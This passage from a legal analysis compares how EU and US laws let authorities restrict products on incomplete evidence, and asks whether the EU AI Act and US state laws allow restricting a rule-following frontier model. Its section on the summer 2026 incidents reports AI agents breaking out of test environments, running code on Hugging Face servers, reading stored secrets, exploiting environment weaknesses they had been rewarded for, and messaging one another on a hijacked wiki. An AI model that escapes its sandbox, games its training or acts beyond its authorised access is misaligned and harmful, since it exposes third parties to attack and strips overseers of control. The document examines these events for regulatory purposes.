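| Compliant products, EU (R33) | "presents a risk" | Authority proves the risk | No | No separate test |
| Consumer products, EU | "evidence" that the product is "dangerous" | Authority proves the danger | No | No. EU-wide emergency action needs a "serious risk" |
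| Consumer products, US | "substantial product hazard" | CPSC proves the hazard | No | Yes. The CPSC can seek a court injunction if it has "reason to believe" there is a hazard |
| Vehicles, US | "defect" that creates an "unreasonable risk" | Government proves a significant number of failures, then the maker must prove unforeseeable abuse | No injury, but usually failures | No separate test |
| Medicines, EU | risk-benefit balance "not favourable" | Authority makes the finding, but the company must keep supplying data | No | Yes. The cause may still be unknown |
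| Drugs and vaccines, US | "not shown to be safe" (drugs) | Company proves safety once new evidence raises doubt | No | Drugs: no, it needs an "imminent hazard". Vaccines: yes, "reasonable grounds to believe" |
| Aircraft, US | "unsafe condition exists" | FAA makes the finding | No | No. The findings are the same but the procedure is faster |
| Pesticides, EU | approval criteria "no longer satisfied" | Commission raises reasonable doubt, then the producer must prove safety | No | No. Emergency action needs a "clear" and "serious" risk |
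| Food in general, EU | "possibility of harmful effects" | Authority identifies the possibility | No | The power covers only temporary measures |
| Authorised GM food and feed, EU | "evident" and "serious risk" | Authority proves the risk | No | No |

None of these laws requires an authority to wait until someone is hurt, although much of the evidence on consumer products and vehicles still comes from accidents.

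### Acting on incomplete science in the EU

The precautionary principle lets an EU authority take protective measures while it is still uncertain whether a risk exists or how large it is. Article 7 of the general food regulation of 2002 sets out a version of this principle. An authority must first assess the available information and identify a possible harm to health. If scientific uncertainty remains, it may adopt provisional measures, but it must keep them proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

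The EU's Court of First Instance defined the limits of the precautionary principle in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making related medicines useless.

Because virginiamycin was an authorised additive, Denmark banned it under an early residual risk clause. The clause, quoted in Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), covered an additive that endangered health "although it complies with the provisions of this Directive". A Danish laboratory conceded in a report that there was no acute threat because doctors in Denmark did not yet use that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk. When Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, the committee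 said it contained nothing new.

The Council, which represents the EU's member governments, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued and lost. The court held that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not rely on "mere conjecture". There had to be some probability of harm, and an authority could not aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

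The court also required an authority to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. The authority may then depart from its experts' opinion, but its reasons must be at least as scientific as theirs. Segnana supported this approach, arguing that scientists should estimate a risk and politically accountable institutions should decide whether society should accept it.

In a parallel case, the court let the Council ban another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without a scientific opinion on that product, because the Council already had evidence about related antibiotics and could treat them as a class. The ruling is relevant to any authority that has tested one product thoroughly and worries about similar ones.

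### Restricting an approved pesticide

Pfizer's case left open whether a product that has passed a full safety assessment deserves stronger protection. Bayer CropScience argued that it does. The company made clothianidin and imidacloprid, two neonicotinoid insecticides that the EU had approved. In March 2012, two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids could seriously weaken bee colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess the chemicals. EFSA found high acute risks from several uses and many gaps in the data. In May 2013, the Commission banned all amateur use and most outdoor uses on about 100 crops.

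In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the restrictions and ruled that the Commission does not need stronger proof for an approved substance than for a new one. The Commission must provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria. The producer must then prove that it does.

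Several other points in the judgment favour early action:

- The Commission can open a review at any time, even without new science. It does need new data to change or withdraw the approval, much as the Court of First Instance's *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) required for medicines.

- It does not have to complete an exhaustive assessment or wait for studies that are under way. The producer has a right to comment, but no right to extra time for research that might fill the gaps.

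- It can restrict uses that nobody has assessed if it can reasonably assume that they pose similar risks. EFSA had not examined spraying the chemicals on leaves. The Commission offered two theories of how the spray could spread through a plant. The lower court rejected one because the studies were too weak, but accepted that spray could fall on the soil and enter through the roots.

- It can take account of likely misuse. In an EU survey, 34% of people read pesticide labels only sometimes or never, and nobody checks how amateurs use these products.

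The law protected bee colonies, while scientists could measure the deaths of individual bees. They agreed that these deaths affected the colony, but did not know how many would endanger it. The court let the Commission act without that number. A regulator of AI models might similarly not know how a score on a laboratory test relates to the harm it fears outside the laboratory.

### When precaution is not enough

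The precautionary principle does not override a stricter threshold in a specific law. The EU authorised MON 810, a genetically modified maize, in 1998. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban on growing it and submitted studies by two Italian research bodies. The Commission saw no urgency, but Italy imposed its own ban in July. In September EFSA found no new evidence in the studies to justify an emergency ban. Italy then prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who had planted the maize.

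In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Italy could not ban an authorised GM product on precaution alone. EU law allowed emergency measures against such products only if it was "evident" that they were likely to pose a "serious" risk. A country therefore needed new evidence, based on reliable science, of a significant risk that clearly jeopardised health or the environment. Making the ban temporary did not lower this threshold. The court reasoned that Article 7 of the food regulation covers all food, including products that nobody has assessed, whereas authorised GM products have already been assessed.

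This seems to conflict with the Bayer ruling, since approval raised the threshold for maize but not for pesticides. The main difference is the procedure. The Commission restricted neonicotinoids through an ordinary review in which Bayer could comment. Pesticide law also has an emergency route, with wording nearly as strict as the GM rule's. An authority with incomplete but solid evidence is therefore probably better off using the ordinary review, if it has time. The neonicotinoid restrictions came about 13 months after the Commission first asked EFSA for a reassessment.

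Italy eventually got its ban without having to prove anything. Under rules adopted in 2015, a country could ask to be excluded from the area where farmers were authorised to grow a GM crop. If the company holding the authorisation did not object within 30 days, the country needed no justification. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld this procedure in February 2026, according to its *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026). If the company did object, the country had to give compelling grounds, according to the court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026). A provider's consent can thus replace evidence, just as the FDA did not have to make a formal finding once Sarepta agreed to stop shipments.

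EU judges check an authority's reasoning but do not choose between competing scientific views. They annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen after criticising the technical input behind it, according to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*. An authority that leaves a product on the market can also lose in court. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union partly annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider its renewal of the insecticide cypermethrin. The European Food Safety Authority had listed a gap in the data as a critical concern, but a lower court had preferred a member state's more reassuring view without explaining why.

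### "Unreasonable risk" in the United States

American law has no general precautionary principle. Many of its safety statutes target an "unreasonable risk", which usually lets an agency weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against what people would lose by avoiding it. If a company challenges the agency, the court often asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's factual findings. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as adequate, even if the judges would have decided differently. This standard applies when the FDA withdraws a drug, for example, but in a dispute over a vehicle recall the court examines the evidence afresh.

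The same phrase, "substantial evidence", has a stricter meaning in drug approvals, where a company normally needs well-controlled trials to show that its drug works.

Courts have disagreed about how far an agency may rely on predictions. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that cut the amount of lead in petrol. Nobody could measure exactly how much harm car exhausts caused, because people also absorbed lead from other sources. Judge Skelly Wright held that the agency could act on a reasoned prediction from incomplete studies. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could justify regulation.

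The Supreme Court set a minimum requirement for evidence in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The workplace safety agency wanted to reduce exposure as far as feasible without first showing that the existing exposure limit left workers at significant risk. The leading opinion required the agency to show this first. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant and that one in a thousand might well be. But it did not demand scientific certainty, and it let the agency err on the side of caution when interpreting the data.

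Two 1983 rulings differ in how far they defer to an agency's scientific judgment. In *Gulf South Insulation*, the Fifth Circuit struck down the CPSC's ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The agency had taken many of its air measurements in homes whose owners had complained, and had based a precise estimate of cancer risk on a single study of about 240 rats. Two months later, in *Baltimore Gas*, a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

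An American agency that had to use laboratory tests of an AI model to predict harm would cite *Baltimore Gas*, and the provider would cite *Gulf South*. The outcome might depend on whether the tests resembled real use and whether the agency had claimed more precision than the tests supported. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so judges now decide for themselves what "unreasonable risk" means, though they still defer to agencies on the facts.

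### When acting early costs less than waiting

A higher evidence threshold makes an authority less likely to restrict a safe product but more likely to leave a dangerous one on sale. The following example uses invented figures to compare these two errors.

An authority thinks there is a 5% chance that a product is dangerous. In three months, a test will show whether it is. If the product is dangerous, it does €20 million of harm each month it is on sale. If it is safe, each month of restriction costs the public and the company €2 million in lost benefits. Without a restriction, the product would stay on sale for another 60 months.

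| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 5% × €1,200m | €60m |
| Restrict permanently now | 95% × €120m | €114m |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 5% × €60m | €3m |
| Restrict until the test, then decide | 95% × €6m | €5.7m |

Waiting for the test is the cheapest choice. The test result is worth €57 million, because the best choice without it would cost €60 million.

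To find the point at which the authority should stop waiting, let *p* be the probability that the product is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do before the result arrives, and *C* the cost of a mistaken restriction over the same period. Restricting first is cheaper if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is true whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). Here that is 6 / 66, or about 9.1%. If the authority thought the chance of danger was 10%, waiting would cost €6 million on average and restricting €5.4 million, so it should restrict.

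Now suppose the harm is irreversible, and three months on sale would cause all €1,200 million of it. This could happen if resistant bacteria spread or people copied a file that nobody could recall. At a 5% chance of danger, waiting costs €60 million and a temporary restriction still costs €5.7 million. The authority should restrict the product if the chance of danger is above 6 / 1,206, or about 0.5%. Even if the test missed one dangerous product in five, this threshold would rise only to about 0.6%.

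A restriction can also be irreversible. If a three-month halt would bankrupt the only company that makes the product, and nobody would make it again, a mistaken restriction costs the full €120 million and the threshold returns to 120 / 1,320, or 9.1%. Irreversible harm is therefore a much stronger argument for restrictions that the authority can easily undo than for those it cannot.

Real authorities rarely have such figures, and EU courts do not insist on them. The General Court's ruling on neonicotinoids, which the Court of Justice of the European Union left in place, required the Commission to consider the likely effects of acting and of not acting, but not to estimate them precisely where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The General Court pointed out that an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle.

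### What lowers the threshold

Authorities generally need a lower probability of harm when the harm would be worse. In the European Commission's risk grid, the probability needed for a serious risk falls to a tenth with each step in severity from moderate injuries upward. The grid grades injuries largely by whether people recover, so irreversible harm also needs a lower probability. An authority can presume a serious risk without this calculation if severe or life-threatening harm is probable and users cannot reasonably protect themselves.

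AI law has no comparable scale. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk as a number, as aviation does for its most critical failures. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure probability for a defined range of inputs, and that statistical tests check whether a system stays within it. Their method covers errors under random variation but excludes deliberate attacks, so it would not measure the risk from someone searching for an instruction that unlocks a dangerous ability.

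Temporary measures need less evidence than permanent ones for food in general, EU medicines and American vaccines, but emergency action on pesticides and American drugs needs more. Legislators seem to require more evidence when they let an authority skip a hearing or bypass the normal decision-maker. A short ban imposed without a hearing may therefore need stronger evidence than a permanent one that follows a full review.

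Who has the data also matters, mainly when the law requires a licence, because a gap in the data can then count against the company, as with Valneva's missing studies. Reporting duties give an authority more data without moving the burden of proof. The vehicle cases are a compromise, because the manufacturer must explain the failures once there are a significant number of them.

Providers of frontier models hold most of the data on what their models can do and how people use them. The EU does not license these models, but Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request safety measures if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". An authority that does not license models could meet almost none of the thresholds in the first table without the power to obtain the provider's data and run its own tests.

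## What the EU AI Act allows against a compliant frontier model

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has an express residual risk clause in Article 82, but it covers AI systems, not the models inside them. A model is the trained program that generates text, code or other output. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or software that ranks job applicants. An authority that finds a frontier model dangerous has to use the powers in Articles 90 to 93 instead, and it isn't clear that the strongest of these works against a provider that has followed the rules.

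### Dangerous systems that comply

Article 82 closely follows R33 but adds fundamental rights to the interests it protects. It applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, such as sorting job applicants, grading exams or deciding who gets a loan.

Suppose a company's hiring software meets every requirement on training data, documentation and human oversight, but rejects people who have been off work with a long illness. The national market surveillance authority would evaluate the software and consult the public body that protects the rights at risk, such as an equality agency. If the authority found that the software complied but still presented a risk, it would order the company to remove the risk without undue delay, and could set a deadline. As under R33, the company must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, and the Commission reviews the order.

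An order restricting one high-risk AI system would not affect the model behind it, and the model's provider could keep supplying it to other developers. National authorities could restrict other high-risk systems that use the model, one at a time, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because its model is powerful.

### Postponed by the Digital Omnibus

Authorities will probably have to wait to use Article 82 even against high-risk systems, because they can hardly find that a system complies with requirements that don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's *Article 82*, which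 includes the amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows no change to the clause itself.

The Omnibus also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the proposal as it stood in May, under which the office would be the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms. A chatbot from a frontier developer would normally fall into the first group.

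It is unclear whether the office could use Article 82 against such a system. The 2024 text of the Act gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems built on a provider's own model, including the powers in the section that contains Article 82. But it gave the office those powers to supervise compliance, and Article 82 applies to systems that already comply. The article also refers to the authority "of a Member State" and requires the Commission to review that authority's measure, so if the office used the article, the Commission would be reviewing its own decision.

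*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the AI Office as having only some of the national authorities' powers, and the office would still need their help with coercive measures in their territory. Even if the office can use the residual risk clause, the system would have to be high-risk, and the postponed dates would apply.

### The route for models

The Act has a separate category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

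An emergent capability can meet this definition even if nobody foresaw it, because its effects become foreseeable once someone demonstrates it. A danger to only a few people probably does not qualify, however serious it is.

Suppose researchers discover, months after a model's release, that it can coordinate thousands of trading accounts well enough to set off a stock market crash. The European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* give the wording of the four powers that the Commission could use:

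1. Alert (Article 90). A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. It must give the relevant facts and its reasons, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach.

2. Information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also demand information that the panel needs for its work, if the panel makes a well-supported request.

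3. Evaluation (Article 92). The AI Office can test the model itself, after consulting the board of member state representatives.

4. Measures (Article 93). The Commission can request that the provider comply with certain obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs the support of a majority of them, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. That is 31 votes if every seat is filled. The AI Office can also start an evaluation without an alert, so a divided panel would not block the case.

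The second power, to request additional information, is the least suited to a compliant model because such requests must normally serve to assess compliance. This may not matter much in practice, since the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Asking how dangerous a model is will therefore usually also help establish whether its provider has complied.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model either to check compliance, when the information from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The second ground doesn't require the office to suspect a breach, so the trading model's provider could not refuse access by proving that it had followed every rule.

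The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers about compliance as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office may use its formal powers if those talks are not sufficient.

### What the Commission can examine

A provider could comply with a request for access and still make the evaluation useless, for example by offering only the public chatbot with its safeguards switched on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, addresses this problem. The Commission's decision must specify the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for:

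- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves

- the infrastructure that hosts the model

- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while testing it

- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that its tests don't take too long. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, because the provider could use the logs to learn which tests the Commission runs and train later models to pass them.

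The office has strong legal rights, but it needs people who can use them. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission also planned to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027.

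The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other in at least the previous 12 months. This may make it harder to appoint some of the most experienced evaluators, who work closely with the companies.

### When the Commission can restrict a model

Article 93(1) begins with the words "where necessary and appropriate" and then lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can request:

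- Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the provider's EU representative.

- Point (b) covers measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.

- Point (c) covers restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

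Point (b) clearly applies to a compliant model, because it requires a concern rather than a breach. If the evaluation confirmed that the trading model was dangerous, the Commission could ask the provider to add safeguards. But point (c), the most drastic, states no condition of its own, so it can be read in at least three ways.

On the broadest reading, the Commission can have a model withdrawn whenever this is necessary and appropriate. Legislators attached a condition to point (b) but not to point (c), which supports this reading. The Commission could then act before finishing an evaluation, which would help if a danger were spreading quickly. But it would also need less evidence to withdraw a model than to ask for a better filter, which legislators probably did not intend.

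On the narrowest reading, point (c) is only a way to enforce the Act's obligations, so the Commission can't use it against a provider that has met them. The best support for this is in the Act's preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164* presents requests for measures as a way to investigate possible infringements, and describes restriction and recall as means of enforcing compliance. However, it also describes risk-reduction measures as means of enforcing compliance, and point (b) allows those without a breach. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles but do not let them override clear ones.

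The third reading is that point (c) requires either a breach or a serious systemic risk. Christoph describes Article 93 this way, saying the office can act when it "identifies noncompliance or serious systemic risk". On this reading the Commission could withdraw the trading model if an evaluation had confirmed the danger and safeguards would not be enough.

Published commentary gives little help in choosing between the broad and narrow readings. Christoph summarises the article without arguing for his reading, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes point (c) without discussing any condition. The arguments for both readings come only from the text of the Act.

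The third reading seems most likely to prevail. Even if a court accepted the broadest reading, it would still ask whether withdrawal was "necessary", and the Commission would struggle to show that it was without first evaluating the model and considering milder measures. The Commission would therefore be wise to evaluate the model first and meet the condition in point (b) anyway. If it could also show a breach, the restriction would be lawful on any of the three readings.

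Article 93 measures are worded as requests, but *The Law of Stop* points out that a provider can be fined under Article 101 for refusing one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A compliant provider's first fine could therefore be for refusing to withdraw its model.

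The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make the commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This may be the quickest way to get an enforceable restriction on a danger that nobody fully understands, because neither side has to concede what point (c) requires.

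### Article 55 as a general safety duty

The Commission may not often need the residual risk reading of Article 93, because Article 55 works much like a general safety duty. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The article also requires them to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

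The duty to mitigate extends beyond a list of known dangers. If researchers show that a model can crash a stock market, a provider that does nothing about it is probably in breach, even though no rule mentions stock markets. The Commission could then fine the provider and would have a much stronger case for restricting the model.

The duty is weaker than the one in consumer law, though, which requires a safe product however careful the company was. Article 55 requires providers to do something about risks, and it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A provider could still have a dangerous but compliant model in several situations:

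- It used the best available tests and they missed the capability. It would have to respond once it learned of the danger, but it could argue that it had complied until then and was still complying while it worked on a remedy.

- It added the best safeguards available, but a substantial risk remained. To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, which is less than removing it.

- The danger was real but not systemic, for example because it affected only a small group of users. Article 55 would not require mitigation, and neither ground for an evaluation would fit the case well.

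Article 101 also limits fines to providers that acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that could not have known about a capability should not be fined for missing it.

### Risks that the Code of Practice does not name

Most large developers try to meet Article 55 by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and experts drafted it to turn the Act's broad duties into specific commitments. According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The Code is the closest thing to a set of written requirements for frontier models, but it is not a harmonised standard and does not create a presumption of conformity.

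The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to always treat four risks as systemic: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The European Commission's similar list of large-scale harms also includes threats to fundamental rights.

Signatories must also list risks outside the four that the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, using what they know about it and similar models. They must then decide which of these risks are systemic and assess those too. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

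A provider that tested only for the four named risks would therefore not be following the Code. The Code improves on the toy standard EN 71-1, which did not cover magnets and contained no instruction to look for other hazards. But while a company can fairly easily show that it tested whether its model helps with biological weapons, nobody can check whether its search for unnamed risks was thorough enough. If the company never considered the risk of a stock market crash, the AI Office would have to show that it should have considered it.

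### Urgent cases

An evaluation could take weeks or months, and the model might cause harm before it ends. Article 5(3) of the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Two conditions apply. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have made a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach unless the provider can rebut it.

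Proof that a model is dangerous is therefore not enough for an interim measure. Suppose the trading model's provider had tested it thoroughly, learned about the danger on Monday and started work on a safeguard the same day. On Tuesday the Commission might have strong evidence that the model could crash a market, but little evidence of a breach. It could negotiate with the provider or try to use Article 93(1)(c), but it would have no clear basis for an immediate order.

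Under the EU AI Act, a temporary measure against an AI model requires signs of a breach, while a permanent one under Article 93 may not. EU medicines law, by contrast, requires less evidence for a temporary restriction, such as the age limit for Ixchiq, than for a permanent one.

The Commission would probably try to bring urgent cases under Article 55. It could argue that releasing a model with such a capability suggests the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art. The provider would answer that nobody else's tests would have found the capability either. A prima facie finding requires much less than full proof, so the Commission might succeed at first, especially if an outside researcher had found the capability with a simple test.

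The provider might also argue that Article 5(3) is invalid. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A court would have to decide whether an order to keep a model off the market is such an arrangement or a new power that only legislators can create.

If the Commission finds nothing in its first investigation, it can still reopen the closed proceedings when the model's systemic risks change significantly. This is useful for emergent capabilities, which may appear only when users combine an old model with a new tool. Before the Commission fines a provider, the provider has procedural rights, including at least 21 days to comment in writing.

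### The break-ins of summer 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after the first serious incidents that might call for them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code) had broken out of one of its test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarised OpenAI's technical report on the breach. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI. According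 to the report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there over two months. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so The Next Web questioned whether any of the Code's deadlines applied.

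The Commission responded in stages. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the requests covered, among other things, protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

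In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected organisations in the EU.

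On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that a spokesperson had confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not announced a restriction on any model.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Both break-ins happened during tests, and the Act largely exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that companies use only for such work, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to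 development and testing. He thought legislators had never imagined agents escaping from tests.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in also affected its customers in the EU.

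The comparison is harder to support from the Act's text, though it is appealing as policy. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and a model that breaks out of a test has not obviously been either. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

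The Commission has better arguments. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act. But OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it never released. Article 55 also covers risks from "development", which suggests that legislators wanted to cover some of what happens before release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that Article 55 covers the development of models it sells, but not models it keeps to itself.

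In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. He notes that aviation has independent investigators who cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

The gap matters for emergent capabilities because they often first appear in a provider's own tests. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have no right to information about a dangerous ability until the model is on sale. Article 93(1)(c) would also be of little use, since an unreleased model cannot be withdrawn from the market. If there were signs of a breach, an interim measure could block the model's release, but it is unclear whether it would stop the provider from using the model internally.

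The planned investigations may show how much of a company's research Article 55 covers. They are less likely to settle whether the Commission can restrict a compliant model, because the Commission would be looking for breaches and neither company has yet had to defend a model that followed every rule.

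## Powers in the United States and other countries, and proposals for new ones

The European Commission at least arguably has the power to withdraw a compliant frontier model, but no American authority has a power designed for that purpose. The two main state laws on frontier models mostly require companies to publish and report information, and Congress has not passed an equivalent. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model that broke no rule would have to adapt an older law on consumer protection, trade or public nuisance.

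### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

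The office can't order a company to withdraw a model. The state attorney general can sue only if there has been a violation, for up to $1 million per violation. If a company followed its framework and then discovered that its model could crash a stock market, it might not even have to report the discovery, because the reporting duty covers incidents, not capabilities.

The framework itself provides one ground for action. A company breaks the law if it promises to hold back any model above a certain level of danger and then releases one. But the company chooses that level, and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

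New York nearly went much further. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting largely by itself in a way that would be a crime for a person. Within those limits the ban was a general safety duty, which the state could have enforced even against a company that had run every test and met every standard.

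Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The signed text still contained the ban and a duty to put safeguards in place before deployment. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called these obligations "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amending bill passed the state Senate 58 to 1 in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The bill removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits.

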